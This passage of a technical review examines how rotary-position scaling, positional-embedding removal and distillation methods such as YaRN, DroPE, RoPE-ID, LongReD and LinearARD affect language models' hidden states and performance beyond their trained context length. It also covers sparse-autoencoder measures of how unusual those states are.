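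- For the output of the attention block, the error kept rising but was almost flat after 100 tokens.
- For the output of the feed-forward block, it peaked at around the tenth token and then declined slightly.
- For the residual stream, it kept rising and levelled off more slowly.

Other layers and autoencoder sizes gave similar curves. The error probably rises because later states contain information from more text, which takes more features to describe. This would fit the finding in *Priors in Time* that activations vary in more independent directions at later positions. At least part of the 12 percent in Llama Scope may be a continuation of this ordinary rise. The error would show that states beyond the trained length are unusual only if it exceeded the level it reaches at late positions within that length, preferably measured with an autoencoder trained on those positions.

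The way an autoencoder's inputs are scaled also affects what it can detect. He et al. divide all hidden states at a given location by the same constant, so a state with an unusual norm still has one after scaling. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), which covers GPT-2 small and a series of models up to GPT-4, first rescales every state to a norm of 1, so its reconstruction error can't reflect changes in norm. Its autoencoders were also trained only on 64-token contexts.

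Reconstruction error has a further blind spot. If a long input moves a state along a direction that the autoencoder already knows, the reconstruction can stay accurate while the wrong features become active. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, a paper from the machine learning conference ICML, try to cover both cases with an energy score:

$$F(h) = \frac{\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2}{s} + \sum_i z_i \ln\frac{1-p_i}{p_i}.$$

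The first term is the reconstruction error divided by $s$, its median on the training data. In the second term, $p_i$ is the share of training examples on which feature $i$ is active. A feature active on 1 percent of them adds 4.6 for each unit of activation, while one active on half of them adds nothing.

Suresh and colleagues tested typing errors, writing style, jailbreak prompts (which try to get a model to ignore its safety training) and faulty speech transcripts, but not input length. Most of their measurements come from a small model trained on simple children's stories, so they could be fairly sure that typing errors were new to it. The model's average energy score was 528 on clean stories, 569 when half the words contained an error and 600 on Shakespeare.

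Their comparison with other measures is relevant to length all the same. The table gives the AUC for telling clean samples from corrupted ones.

| Measure | 20% of words with errors | 80% of words with errors |
|---|---|---|
| Energy score | 0.815 | 0.999 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.762 | 0.982 |
| Entropy | 0.573 | 0.784 |

The energy score and Mahalanobis distance both detected the shift, but their scores for individual samples were almost unrelated when there were few errors. Their correlation was −0.07 at 20 percent corruption and 0.66 at 80 percent. The higher correlation is probably due partly to pooling clean and heavily corrupted samples, since any two measures that rise with corruption will correlate across such a pool. The change just past the trained length might also be subtle, in which case the choice of measure could determine which inputs seem abnormal.

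The energy score would need adjusting for long inputs. Suresh and colleagues often count the distinct features that become active anywhere in a sample. This number grows with text length, so a study of length would have to count features per token. It would also have to estimate the frequencies $p_i$ from late positions within the trained length. Otherwise, features that are common in long documents but rare in short ones would raise the score even if the model were working normally.

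## Whether rescaling rotary angles is enough to extend the context

Sun and Hsieh greatly improved their small model's predictions on long books by changing only its RoPE base. RoPE scaling adjusts the rotation frequencies so that longer inputs produce angles that occurred in training. If new angles were the only problem, the right frequencies would let a rotary model use longer texts without further training.

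### How each method changes the frequencies

Most of these methods multiply the frequency $\theta_j$ of each rotary pair $j$ by a factor $\gamma_j$, so that $\theta'_j = \gamma_j\,\theta_j$, and differ only in how they choose $\gamma_j$. Let $L$ be the trained length, $L'$ the new length and $s = L'/L$ the extension factor. Extending Llama 2 7B from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens gives $s = 4$. The model's pair 55 turns 86 degrees over the trained length and, without rescaling, would turn 343 degrees over the new one.

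Position interpolation, which Shouyuan Chen and colleagues proposed in 2023, slows every pair equally:

$$\gamma_j = \frac{1}{s}.$$

Pair 55 then turns 86 degrees over 16,384 tokens, as it did over 4,096 in training. But the fast pairs slow down too. Pair 0 normally turns 57 degrees from one token to the next, and now takes four tokens to turn that far. A head that uses this angle to find the previous token may therefore attend to the token four places back.

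NTK-aware scaling avoids this by slowing the fast pairs less. An online user called bloc97 posted it on Reddit in June 2023 and named it after the neural tangent kernel, a theory of how networks learn. With pairs numbered from 0,

$$\gamma_j = s^{-2j/(d-2)},$$

which is the same as multiplying the base by $s^{d/(d-2)}$. In the example the base rises from 10,000 to about 40,900. Pair 0 keeps its speed, and pair 63 slows by exactly a factor of four. Pair 55 keeps 30 percent of its speed and turns 102 degrees over the full input, slightly more than in training. Dynamic NTK recalculates $s$ from the current length, so the base is about 20,200 at 8,192 tokens and only reaches 40,900 at 16,384.

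Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (2023), in *YaRN*, treat the pairs according to how many turns they complete in training. If $r_j = L\theta_j/2\pi$ is that number, YaRN uses

$$\gamma_j = \frac{1-\kappa_j}{s} + \kappa_j, \qquad \kappa_j = \min\Big(1,\ \max\Big(0,\ \frac{r_j - 1}{32 - 1}\Big)\Big).$$

Pairs that complete more than 32 turns keep their speed, those that complete less than one slow by the full factor of four, and the rest slow by a smaller factor. Pair 55 completes a quarter of a turn, so it slows by the full factor. Pair 30 completes 8.7 turns and keeps 44 percent of its speed.

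YaRN also lowers the softmax temperature, by multiplying every attention score by

$$(1 + 0.1 \ln s)^2,$$

which is 1.30 for a fourfold extension. In the earlier example of one relevant token with a score 10 above the rest, this raises the token's weight at 16,384 tokens from 0.57 to 0.96. YaRN therefore addresses dilution as well as unseen angles, so its success can't be credited to the angles alone.

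Developers can also simply choose a much larger base, as Xiong and colleagues did in 2023. Changing the base from $b$ to $\beta$ gives

$$\gamma_j = (\beta/b)^{-2j/d}.$$

With a base of 500,000, the value that Llama 3 uses, pair 55 turns only 12 degrees over 16,384 tokens, so inputs could be much longer before its angle left the range seen in training. But the pair now turns 3 degrees over a distance of 4,096 tokens, and the weights were trained with it turning 86 degrees over that distance.

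| Method | Pair 0 | Pair 30 | Pair 55 | Pair 63 | Turn of pair 55 over 16,384 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No scaling | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 343° |
| Position interpolation | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 86° |
| NTK-aware scaling | 1 | 0.52 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 102° |
| YaRN | 1 | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 86° |
| Base of 500,000 | 1 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 12° |

The middle columns give $\gamma_j$, the share of its original speed that each pair keeps.

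LongRoPE (2024) and LongRoPE2 (2025) replace the formula with a search. LongRoPE tries many sets of slowdown factors, with one factor per pair, then keeps the best sets and varies them. If such a search slowed pair 55 by a factor of five, the pair would turn 69 degrees over the full input. Wertheimer and colleagues note that LongRoPE reached contexts of over 2 million tokens, but used several rounds of training on long texts.

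Index-remapping methods change the distances between tokens rather than the rotary frequencies. Self-Extend keeps exact distances for nearby tokens and merges distant tokens into groups that share a position. With exact distances up to 1,024 and groups of five beyond that, a distance of 16,384 becomes $1{,}024 + 15{,}360/5 = 4{,}096$. Every angle is then within the trained range, but the rotation no longer encodes the order of tokens within a distant group.

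All of these methods create combinations of angles that did not occur in training, even when each angle did. Under YaRN, two tokens 16,000 places apart have the fast-pair angles of that distance but the slow-pair angles of a distance of 4,000. Keeping each pair within its training range therefore does not guarantee that the model's inputs resemble those in training.

### What scaling achieves without further training

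There is strong evidence that rescaling works better than direct extrapolation. When Dong and colleagues doubled the length of their model's inputs, Dynamic NTK kept perplexity nearly unchanged. Wertheimer and colleagues found that rescaling also helped retrieval. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 4,096-token texts with a rotary base of 500,000. Without rescaling, its average RULER score was 0.14 at 8,000 tokens and 0.01 at 16,000. YaRN raised these scores to 45.09 and 40.14.

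In the AdaRoPE experiments by Wang and colleagues, YaRN also worked well on Llama 3 8B up to 32,000 tokens. They used it to extend the context from 8,000 to 64,000 tokens without changing the weights. The model scored 71.10 at 16,000 tokens and 66.84 at 32,000, then fell to 12.80 at 64,000. The eightfold extension should have kept the slow pairs within their trained range up to 64,000 tokens, so single angles unseen in training don't explain the fall.

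Wang and colleagues also trained the model with LoRA, which learns small additions to the existing weights, on 600 million tokens of books. This raised the score at 64,000 tokens to 61.60 with YaRN's angles unchanged, so part of the problem was how the weights used those angles. But AdaRoPE achieved about four fifths of that gain without changing the weights, so much of YaRN's weakness seems to come from its choice of angles and temperature. Most of the frequency changes AdaRoPE learned were in the slow pairs.

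Peng and colleagues' main claim for YaRN is also about further training, which they report needed 10 times fewer tokens and 2.5 times fewer steps than earlier extension methods. Wang and colleagues list YaRN, Llama 3's own frequency scheme and the Qwen models' logarithmic temperature among the popular extensions. Gelberg and colleagues say that scaling still depends on expensive training with long texts before a model makes meaningful use of the added context. RoPE scaling is therefore usually the starting point for context-extension training.

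### The objection that scaling must distort distant attention

Gelberg and colleagues argue that no choice of frequencies can fully solve the problem. Keeping a slow pair within its trained range on an input $s$ times longer means lowering its frequency by at least a factor of $s$. According to Barbero and colleagues' measurements, the heads that match tokens by meaning use these slow pairs, so scaling would disturb those heads most, especially at long range.

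Scaling changes the angle by $(1-\gamma_j)\,\theta_j$ for every token of separation, so the disturbance grows with distance. In the Llama 2 example, pair 55 normally turns 8 degrees over 400 tokens, and YaRN reduces this to 2 degrees. Over 4,000 tokens, it reduces the turn from 84 degrees to 21.

Gelberg and colleagues looked for this effect in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, with an extension factor of two. YaRN barely changed the average attention of a head that attends by position. In a head that attends by meaning, it substantially shifted attention among the tokens around a planted sentence. This fits the argument, but they show only one head of each kind.

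A change in attention isn't necessarily harmful. Suppose a query and a key match perfectly before rotation. At a distance of 4,000 tokens, the cosine for pair 55 is 0.11 without scaling and 0.93 with YaRN, so scaling makes a distant match score more like a nearby one. It does the same for distant tokens that match only partly. Whether the head still picks out the right token depends on the other pairs and on the competing tokens, which the argument doesn't cover.

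Scaling also does not always need to compress the slow pairs fully. Gelberg and colleagues trained a 494-million-parameter model at 1,024 tokens with a base of 1,000,000 and tested it at 2,048. Of the model's 32 pairs, 20 do not complete a turn in training. NTK-aware scaling slows only the slowest of these by the full factor of two, so the other 19 still reach some new angles. NTK-aware scaling still beat YaRN on all three retrieval tasks. This agrees with Lu and colleagues' finding that some pairs tolerate angles far outside their trained range.

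### Evidence that a scaled model ignores distant text

The more serious part of the objection is an experiment in which Gelberg and colleagues compared YaRN with a baseline that crops the input to the trained length, keeping only the most recent text. Both kept perplexity steady on longer inputs, but neither could retrieve information placed far from the question.

The results for SmolLM, a 362-million-parameter model with a trained length of 2,048 tokens, closely match those expected from a model that reads the last 2,048 tokens perfectly and ignores everything else. The test hides one number in a long text and averages the success rate over all depths, so such a model should score 50 percent at twice the trained length, 25 percent at four times and 12.5 percent at eight times.

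| Success rate at | 2 times the trained length | 4 times | 8 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect reading of the last 2,048 tokens only | 50.0 | 25.0 | 12.5 |
| YaRN | 48.25 | 25.62 | 12.18 |
| NTK-aware scaling | 29.84 | 14.37 | 7.19 |
| LongRoPE2 | 44.20 | 26.20 | 16.45 |
| DroPE | 74.92 | 55.00 | 52.20 |

YaRN's scores are within two points of the prediction at every length. These averages don't prove that the model found only recent numbers, because occasional successes at every depth could produce the same averages. But Gelberg and colleagues observed the failure at distant positions directly in their comparison with cropping, and the near-exact halving is hard to explain otherwise. NTK-aware scaling shows the same pattern with lower scores. LongRoPE2 does slightly better than cropping at eight times the trained length, which suggests that the scaling factors found by its search let the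 model use a little of the more distant text.

### Removing the rotation after training

DroPE (dropping positional embeddings), the method in the last row, turns a rotary model into a NoPE model. Gelberg and colleagues train a model with RoPE, remove the rotation from every layer, and briefly continue training at the original length.

The method keeps RoPE for most of training because it helps the model learn. At the start of training, token embeddings are all close to one another, so attention in a model without positional embeddings is nearly uniform. The paper proves that this uniformity persists through the layers and limits how fast attention to particular positions can develop. From the start, RoPE makes attention depend on the distance between tokens. After 16 billion tokens, validation perplexity was 23.77 for a model trained without RoPE and 21.72 for one trained with it. A model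 trained with RoPE for the first 14 billion tokens and without it for the last 2 billion reached 21.73.

Some retraining seems necessary. Wang and colleagues, in their work on layer-specific scaling, switched off RoPE in layers 2 to 4 of existing models without retraining them and examined the hidden states after layer 4. Tokens' hidden states became more similar to the average of the first 128 tokens as the text went on, whereas normally they become less similar. The later layers would therefore receive inputs unlike those they were trained on.

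The fairest test of DroPE uses the models that Gelberg and colleagues trained from scratch, because they were all trained on about the same number of tokens. The table gives the percentage of successful trials at 2,048 tokens, twice the trained length. In each task, the model must retrieve the values of several keys, the value of one key among several, or all the values of one key.

| Method | Several keys | One key among several | Several values |
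|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE, unscaled | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Position interpolation | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| NTK-aware scaling | 21.1 | 19.4 | 16.5 |
| YaRN | 17.8 | 0.5 | 14.6 |
| NoPE throughout | 9.2 | 36.2 | 21.4 |
| DroPE | 28.0 | 41.6 | 23.3 |

Position interpolation did no better than leaving the angles unchanged, even though it keeps the angles of every pair of dimensions within their trained range. This is further evidence that staying within that range is not enough. A plausible cause is that position interpolation slows the fast-rotating pairs, because NTK-aware scaling and YaRN largely avoid slowing them and both did better.

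DroPE scored highest on all three tasks, though its lead over NoPE on the last was small. Part of its advantage comes from a change besides removing the angles. Gelberg and colleagues also multiply the attention scores by a factor that they fit on held-out texts of the target length. For the model trained from scratch, the factor is $1 + 0.412\ln s$, where $s$ is the ratio of the target length to the trained length. This gives 1.29 at twice the trained length. For SmolLM the factor is $1 + 0.103\ln s$, which gives 1.07. The method therefore doesn't require training the weights on long texts, but it needs some long texts to fit the factor, and the right factor differs a lot between models.

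The SmolLM comparison is less fair to scaling. The DroPE version was trained on 30 to 120 billion extra tokens at the original length, with query and key normalisation added, while the scaled versions used the existing model. The extra training could explain some of DroPE's lead, but it wouldn't explain why YaRN's scores match those of a cropped input.

DroPE's lead also shrinks on broader tests. Across LongBench, a collection of long-text tasks such as question answering and summarisation, SmolLM scored 13.81 with DroPE and 13.07 with YaRN. On one LongBench question-answering task, DroPE scored slightly below YaRN on inputs up to twice the trained length (32.82 to 33.96), but well above it on inputs four to eight times the trained length (30.07 to 20.08). Real questions often need only part of a document, so a model that uses only the recent text can still answer some of them.

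AdaRoPE greatly improved Llama 3 8B at eight times its trained length without removing RoPE, which is evidence against Gelberg and colleagues' claim that scaling is bound to fail. Their claim may still hold for methods that apply one formula to every head.

### Separating the accounts with RoPE-ID

Wertheimer and colleagues trained several models that differ mainly in how they rotate queries and keys, so the causes are easier to separate. Their own design, RoPE-ID (ID stands for "in distribution"), rotates half the coordinates in each head and leaves the other half unrotated. The slowest rotating pair makes two full turns in 4,096 tokens, so training covers every angle. The fastest makes one turn every 32 tokens, compared with one about every six tokens in ordinary RoPE. On longer inputs, one version also uses YaRN's temperature formula.

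Each model in the table has 1 billion parameters and was trained on 21 billion tokens in texts of 4,096 tokens. The scores are averages over the 13 RULER tasks.

| Model | 4,000 tokens | 8,000 | 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RoPE | 39.72 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| All pairs fast | 16.04 | 7.60 | 2.37 |
| Ordinary RoPE on half the coordinates | 43.07 | 0.14 | 0 |
| RoPE-ID without temperature scaling | 39.15 | 29.71 | 14.29 |
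| RoPE-ID with temperature scaling | 39.15 | 35.64 | 30.83 |
| Ordinary RoPE with YaRN | 40.24 | 35.55 | 30.25 |

(Ordinary RoPE and YaRN should be identical at 4,000 tokens. They match on 12 of the 13 tasks, and the remaining ordinary RoPE score repeats the value of another task, so 39.72 is probably a copying error for 40.24.)

In the model with only fast pairs, every pair completes a turn within the trained length, so longer contexts produce no unseen angles. The sudden collapse disappears, but the model already does badly at 4,000 tokens and keeps getting worse as the context grows. This fits Men and colleagues' finding that fast rotation prevents a head from matching distant tokens.

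Rotating only half the coordinates leaves the other half as a stable way for heads to match tokens at any distance, and the model beats ordinary RoPE within the trained length. It still collapses at 8,000 tokens, because slow pairs in the rotating half reach angles not seen in training and produce misleading scores that the stable half can't offset.

The strongest evidence for the angle account is the comparison between this model and RoPE-ID without temperature scaling. Both rotate half the coordinates, but RoPE-ID has no pairs slow enough to leave their trained range. At 8,000 tokens, RoPE-ID scores 29.71 and this model scores 0.14. The models were trained separately and also differ in their fastest frequencies, but angles outside the trained range are probably the main cause of so large a gap.

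Temperature scaling raises scores at long contexts even when the rotary angles stay the same. The versions of RoPE-ID with and without it share the same weights, and they score identically at 4,000 tokens, where the temperature factor is 1. At 16,000 tokens the factor is 1.30, and scaling raises the average score from 14.29 to 30.83. On one task with a single planted number, the score rises from 19.4 to 98.6. In the 3-billion-parameter model, the average rises from 21.95 to 42.0. We would expect this gain if dilution remains a problem once the angles are under control, but sharper attention also strengthens any sink that still has the highest score, so part of the gain may come from better sinks. The exact strength of the scaling matters little, since the score at 16,000 tokens stayed between 29.5 and 31.2 when Wertheimer and colleagues changed the exponent in the formula from 2 to 1.5 or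 3.

The experiments are less informative about attention sinks. Wertheimer and colleagues designed RoPE-ID to keep the clusters of keys and queries apart so that the sink would keep working, and they confirm that the clusters stay stable as the input grows. But the design also removes unseen angles, so either change could explain its success. They describe their two conditions as necessary but not sufficient: lasting separation of the clusters and a full range of rotation within the trained length.

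Two ablations suggest that training a model on every angle once may not be enough. When the slowest-rotating pair of dimensions made one turn in 4,096 tokens instead of two, the score at 16,000 tokens fell from 30.83 to 16.07. Few pairs of tokens in a text are separated by nearly its whole length, so with a single turn the model gets little training on the last part of the circle. With two turns, every angle also occurs at distances below 2,048. This would explain the difference, but nobody has tested it.

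The other ablation changed the share of coordinates that rotate.

| Share of coordinates that rotate | 4,000 tokens | 8,000 | 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One eighth | 46.30 | 35.12 | 2.18 |
| One quarter | 41.59 | 38.75 | 36.41 |
| One half | 39.15 | 35.64 | 30.83 |
| Seven eighths | 34.23 | 16.11 | 9.05 |

Rotating a smaller share of the coordinates helps until the share falls to one eighth, where the model does best at 4,000 tokens and collapses at 16,000. Wertheimer and colleagues suspect that a model with too few rotating coordinates learns to infer position from gradual changes in its internal vectors, which don't continue the same way on longer inputs. That would be the positional drift Dong and colleagues measured, but there are no hidden-state measurements here to confirm it.

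RoPE-ID is designed for new models, so it can't extend the context of an existing one. It also isn't clearly better than YaRN. On LongBench at 16,000 tokens, RoPE-ID scored 15.80 and YaRN 14.09 with 1 billion parameters, but with 3 billion RoPE-ID scored 17.94 and YaRN 19.63. After further training in stages up to 128,000 tokens, the 1-billion-parameter models scored 12.25 at that length with YaRN, 19.78 with RoPE-ID and 29.23 with both. The combination was best at every tested length, which suggests that the two methods correct partly different problems.

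### Why YaRN does well in some tests and badly in others

YaRN matched RoPE-ID in Wertheimer and colleagues' tests but did no better than cropping in Gelberg and colleagues'. Both groups used retrieval tasks from RULER, so the choice of benchmark can't explain the difference. On the simplest single-number task, Wertheimer and colleagues' 1-billion-parameter model with YaRN succeeded in 97.6 percent of trials at 8,000 tokens and 99.8 percent at 16,000. The model clearly used distant text, because the numbers were hidden at all depths and a model that reads only the last 4,096 tokens could succeed in only about 50 percent of trials at 8,000 tokens and 25 percent at 16,000.

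The two studies' results conflict less on harder tasks. At twice the trained length, YaRN scored 23.1 in one study and 17.8 in the other when the question was about several keys, and 22.2 and 14.6 when one key had several values. The large gap is on the task with one key among several, where YaRN scored 62 and 0.5. The score of 0.5 is odd, because a question about one key should be no harder than a question about several.

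The RoPE base may explain some of the difference. YaRN worked best in Wertheimer and colleagues' model and Llama 3 8B, which both have a base of 500,000. SmolLM, where it behaved like cropping, has a base of 10,000. By Men and colleagues' analysis, a small base should make it harder for a model to tell a distant match from a random token, even when all the angles were seen in training. But the model that Gelberg and colleagues trained from scratch has a base of 1,000,000, so the base can't be the whole explanation. That model was also smaller than Wertheimer and colleagues' and had a trained length of only 1,024 tokens, a quarter of theirs. Settling this would take an experiment that varied the base, model size and trained length separately.

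### What scaling changes on short inputs

Scaling prevents the collapse on long inputs but lowers performance on shorter ones. Wang and colleagues found that setting up YaRN for 64,000 tokens lowered Llama 3 8B's RULER score at its trained length of 8,000 tokens from 82.37 to 75.76, and its average on seven short language tests from 64.79 to 62.53. The 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2 lost more, dropping from 48.50 to 24.73 on RULER at 8,000 tokens.

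Scaling can also change which part of the text a model uses. In their work on layer-specific scaling, Wang and colleagues asked models questions about sets of documents. For Vicuna 7B, a chat model based on Llama 2, position interpolation raised accuracy from 55.6 to 59.6 percent when the answer was in the middle and lowered it from 60.2 to 59.8 percent when the answer was at the end. They describe this drop as a general weakness of using one scaling factor for every layer. Their method instead searches for a separate factor for each layer, which gave 61.6 percent in the middle and 61.4 percent at the end. A loss of 0.4 points is too small to establish the weakness, although a second model, StableBeluga 7B, lost 1.4 points at the end.

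They also provide one of the few direct measurements of how scaling affects hidden states. Using 50 texts, they compared the last token's hidden state with the average hidden state of the middle third of the text. The cosine similarity rose as they increased the scaling factor, which they take as a sign that the last token draws more on the middle. But they don't report how similar the hidden states of unrelated tokens became. Sun and Hsieh found that hidden states can become more alike in general, which would also raise this similarity.

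Rescaling the rotary frequencies alters the attention scores between nearly all pairs of tokens, including the first few hundred, and therefore changes their hidden states. With a fixed scaling factor, this happens even on short inputs, so the hidden states at token 500 differ somewhat from the original model's, even though the weights and the text are the same. With dynamic scaling, inputs up to the trained length keep their original hidden states. Beyond that length, the frequencies depend on the length of the input, so when the model processes a 16,000-token text from the start, its hidden state at token 500 differs from the one it computes for the first 500 tokens alone. Comparing short and long inputs under dynamic scaling therefore also means comparing different rotary frequencies.

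## What training on longer texts does to hidden states

Context-extension training usually follows RoPE scaling. *LongReD* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured whether this training returns the hidden states on short texts to what they were before the scaling or produces different ones that work about as well.

### How closely extended models match the original

Dong and colleagues ran the same texts through the original and the extended model and compared them in two ways. Hidden-state similarity is the average cosine similarity between the two models' states for the same token at the same layer. With $T$ tokens, and a hat for the extended model,

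$$\mathrm{Sim}_l = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{h_{l,t}\cdot \hat h_{l,t}}{\lVert h_{l,t}\rVert\,\lVert \hat h_{l,t}\rVert}.$$

The second measure compares the attention weights of each head, using the KL divergence between the two distributions:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{j=1}^{t} a_{t,j}\ln\frac{a_{t,j}}{\hat a_{t,j}}.$$

The divergence is zero if the attention weights are identical. If the original head splits its attention 0.8 to 0.2 between two tokens and the extended head splits it equally, the divergence is 0.19.

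They used 1,000 texts of 8,192 tokens, the length Llama 3 8B was originally trained on, so neither model had to extrapolate. They trained two of the extended models themselves, on a billion tokens each. Gradient AI made the third by extending the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3. In the table, "before" means after the change of RoPE base but before any training.

| Extended to | New RoPE base | Similarity before | Similarity after | KL before (× 10⁻⁵) | KL after (× 10⁻⁵) |
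|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 tokens | 20 million | 0.92 | 0.95 | 3.51 | 1.51 |
| 128,000 tokens | 100 million | 0.83 | 0.94 | 6.74 | 1.68 |
| 262,000 tokens | 280 million | 0.76 | 0.91 | 8.75 | 2.50 |

Training closes about 65 and 63 percent of the gap between the hidden states' similarity and 1 after the two larger extensions, and 38 percent after the smallest. The states still differ noticeably after training. A similarity of 0.94 corresponds to an angle of 20 degrees, and if the two states have the same norm, their difference is a vector about a third as long as either.

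It is less clear how much of this difference comes from the longer context. Any further training on a billion tokens would change the hidden states somewhat, and no control model received the same amount of training at the original length and base. The similarities also lack a baseline like Sun and Hsieh's, so they may make the two models look more alike than they are.

The KL values are useful only for comparing models. Taken literally, a divergence of 0.00007 would mean that less than 1 percent of a head's attention had moved, which is hard to reconcile with a similarity of 0.83. The reported values may be averages over all pairs of tokens rather than over queries, in which case the divergence per query would be thousands of times larger.

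### Similarity and short-text performance

Dong and colleagues then tested whether models that drift further also lose more ability. They compared 15 extended versions of Llama 3 8B on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge with short questions. The models differed in RoPE base, scaling method and target length. Those with higher hidden-state similarity tended to keep more of the original MMLU score, with a correlation of about 0.95. A model with a similarity of 0.946 kept 96 percent of its score, and one at 0.862 kept 87 percent.

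Dong and colleagues conclude that the shift in hidden states is a significant cause of the loss. The design can't establish this, because a more drastic change to the rotary frequencies could lower hidden-state similarity and MMLU scores independently. In one series of models, only the rotary base varied, from 5 million to $5 \times 10^{20}$, and the two measures fell together. We would expect this whether the hidden states cause the loss or merely reflect disrupted attention.

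Models with similar drift can also lose different amounts of performance. Two models had similarities of 0.901 and 0.900, but the first kept 88 percent of its MMLU score and the second 91 percent. The similarity is averaged over all tokens and layers, so it can't show whether the change affects something the test depends on.

### Forgetting during training

Performance on short texts also depends on how long the model is trained. Dong and colleagues tested checkpoints from a model's extension to a context of 32,000 tokens. Scores on four short-text benchmarks recovered within about 32 steps, or roughly 66 million tokens, then gradually fell as training continued. The recovery is consistent with the model adapting to its new rotary angles, while the later decline looks like catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new data erodes abilities that the new data doesn't exercise.

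Long-context ability may not need much more training than this. *A Controllable Examination for Long-Context Language Models* (2025) tested checkpoints of Qwen2.5-7B during an extension from 4,096 to 32,768 tokens. Retrieval accuracy peaked at 4,000 steps, then dipped slightly and levelled off. In both cases most of the benefit came early, though the step counts can't be compared without the batch sizes.

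In Dong and colleagues' experiment, replacing half of the long texts with texts of 8,000 tokens reduced the forgetting more on some tests than on others. The score on PIQA, a test of physical common sense, rose from 74.1 to 78.2, about its original level. The score on HumanEval, a programming test, rose only from 14.0 to 16.5, compared with 34.8 before the extension.

Dong and colleagues didn't report hidden-state similarity at these checkpoints. The states might keep getting closer to the original ones while the scores fall, or they might move away again after the first 32 steps. Only the second pattern would support drift as the explanation for forgetting. They also note that other developers trained on more than 100 billion tokens and found some short-text abilities largely unaffected or improved, so the decline may be specific to short training runs.

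### Training the model to keep its old hidden states

LongReD, short for long-context pre-training with restoration distillation, uses the original model as a teacher. It combines three kinds of training:

- Ordinary next-token prediction on long texts.
- Short-text distillation, which gives both models the same 1,024-token text and rewards the extended model for matching the original's hidden states in a few layers. These are the layers where attention changed most, plus the last one.
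- Short-to-long distillation, which gives both models the same text at the original trained length but spreads the extended model's position indices over the new context. The extended model has to match the original's last-layer states even though parts of the text are now much further apart.

The table compares LongReD with training on long texts alone. The short-text score averages 17 benchmarks.

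| Model and new length | Original, short texts | Long texts only, short texts | LongReD, short texts | Long texts only, RULER | LongReD, RULER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, 32,000 | 55.2 | 51.0 | 54.6 | 82.8 | 84.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, 128,000 | 55.2 | 50.1 | 53.9 | 69.7 | 68.4 |
| Mistral 7B, 128,000 | 51.1 | 40.7 | 47.7 | 44.6 | 53.6 |

LongReD's training data include higher-quality short texts, but these don't fully explain its improvement on short texts. Ordinary training on the same mixture gave Llama 3 an average score of only 45.9 after the extension to 32,000 tokens. That average exaggerates the damage because it includes near-zero scores on two reading tests. The score on a third reading test was unchanged, which suggests that the model answered the other two in the wrong format. But the average programming score was also much lower, at 27.4 compared with 39.7 for LongReD.

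Matching the original model more completely made the new model worse on long inputs. Distilling every layer instead of six lowered the RULER score from 85.0 to 81.5. Lengthening the texts used for short-text distillation from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens lowered it to 75.5 but changed scores on short-text tests little. In the model distilled on 8,192-token texts, Dong and colleagues found a sharp break in the positional vectors at the edge of the original context.

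Their earlier work suggests a reason. Rescaling the rotary frequencies stretched the positional vectors over the longer input, so a model extended this way should have a different positional vector at token 8,000 than the original had. If training forces the first 8,192 positions to keep their old vectors, the pattern can't stretch, and the vectors at the new positions no longer continue it smoothly. This explanation is untested, but if it is right, fully restoring the old hidden states conflicts with handling longer texts.

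### Restoring relations between tokens

Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *LinearARD*, object that hidden states give only an indirect signal, since rescaling acts on queries and keys. Their method compares tokens with one another inside each model. For the queries $Q$ of one head, with the causal mask $M$, it computes

$$R^Q = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QQ^\top}{\sqrt d} + M\right)$$

and does the same for keys and for values. Each row of $R^Q$ describes how strongly one token's query resembles those of the tokens before it. Training minimises the KL divergence between these rows in the original and the extended model, by default only in the last layer.

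Matching these relations is a weaker constraint than matching the vectors themselves. If the same rotation were applied to every query in a head, their dot products would not change, and neither would $R^Q$. The loss could therefore reach zero without the vectors returning to their old directions.

Yang and colleagues extended the context windows of three models to 32,000 tokens with position interpolation. Before any further training, this lowered Llama 2 7B's average on eight short-text tests from 54.7 to 34.2. Training on 4.25 million tokens with their method, LinearARD, raised it to 50.9. That recovered 82 percent of the lost points, compared with 87 percent for Llama 3 8B and 88 percent for Mistral 7B. The paper reports a 93 percent recovery for Llama 2, which is the new score divided by the original one. By that measure the model was already at 63 percent before the training, partly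 because guessing gets some answers right.

With the same number of tokens, ordinary training and LongReD recovered much less than LinearARD and scored almost zero on RULER. This comparison favours LinearARD, because ordinary training of Llama 2 had 8 optimiser steps, while LinearARD had 160 smaller ones. With 256 million tokens, Llama 2's short-text averages were close, at 52.2 for ordinary training, 52.8 for LongReD and 53.4 for LinearARD.

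Aligning only one of the first four layers of Llama 2 recovered little, aligning one of layers 5 to 8 recovered much more, and the benefit levelled off in the later layers. Aligning the last layer alone recovered 89.8 percent of the original score on four tests, compared with 93.6 percent for all 32 layers. A loss at the last layer can adjust the query, key and value weights in all the layers below it, while a loss at layer 2 can adjust only two layers, so these results don't show that the damage is in the upper layers.

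The value relations are the most informative about hidden states because rotation doesn't change the values. If the model's weights are unchanged, value relations can shift only if the hidden states entering the layer shift. Leaving value relations out of the loss lowered the average score on the four tests from 56.1 to 54.3.

Yang and colleagues also separated restoration from training on long texts. LinearARD's first stage uses texts within the original trained length, and the second is ordinary training on 32,768-token sequences totaling about 2 million tokens.

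| Model and training | Short-text average | RULER, 8,000 tokens | 16,000 | 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, restoration only | 51.7 | 46.5 | 42.5 | 21.4 |
| Llama 2 7B, both stages | 51.9 | 74.9 | 67.4 | 47.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, restoration only | 56.6 | 62.1 | 61.3 | 46.9 |
| Llama 3 8B, both stages | 57.5 | 79.7 | 71.7 | 51.9 |
| Mistral 7B, restoration only | 57.3 | 52.8 | 36.7 | 8.0 |
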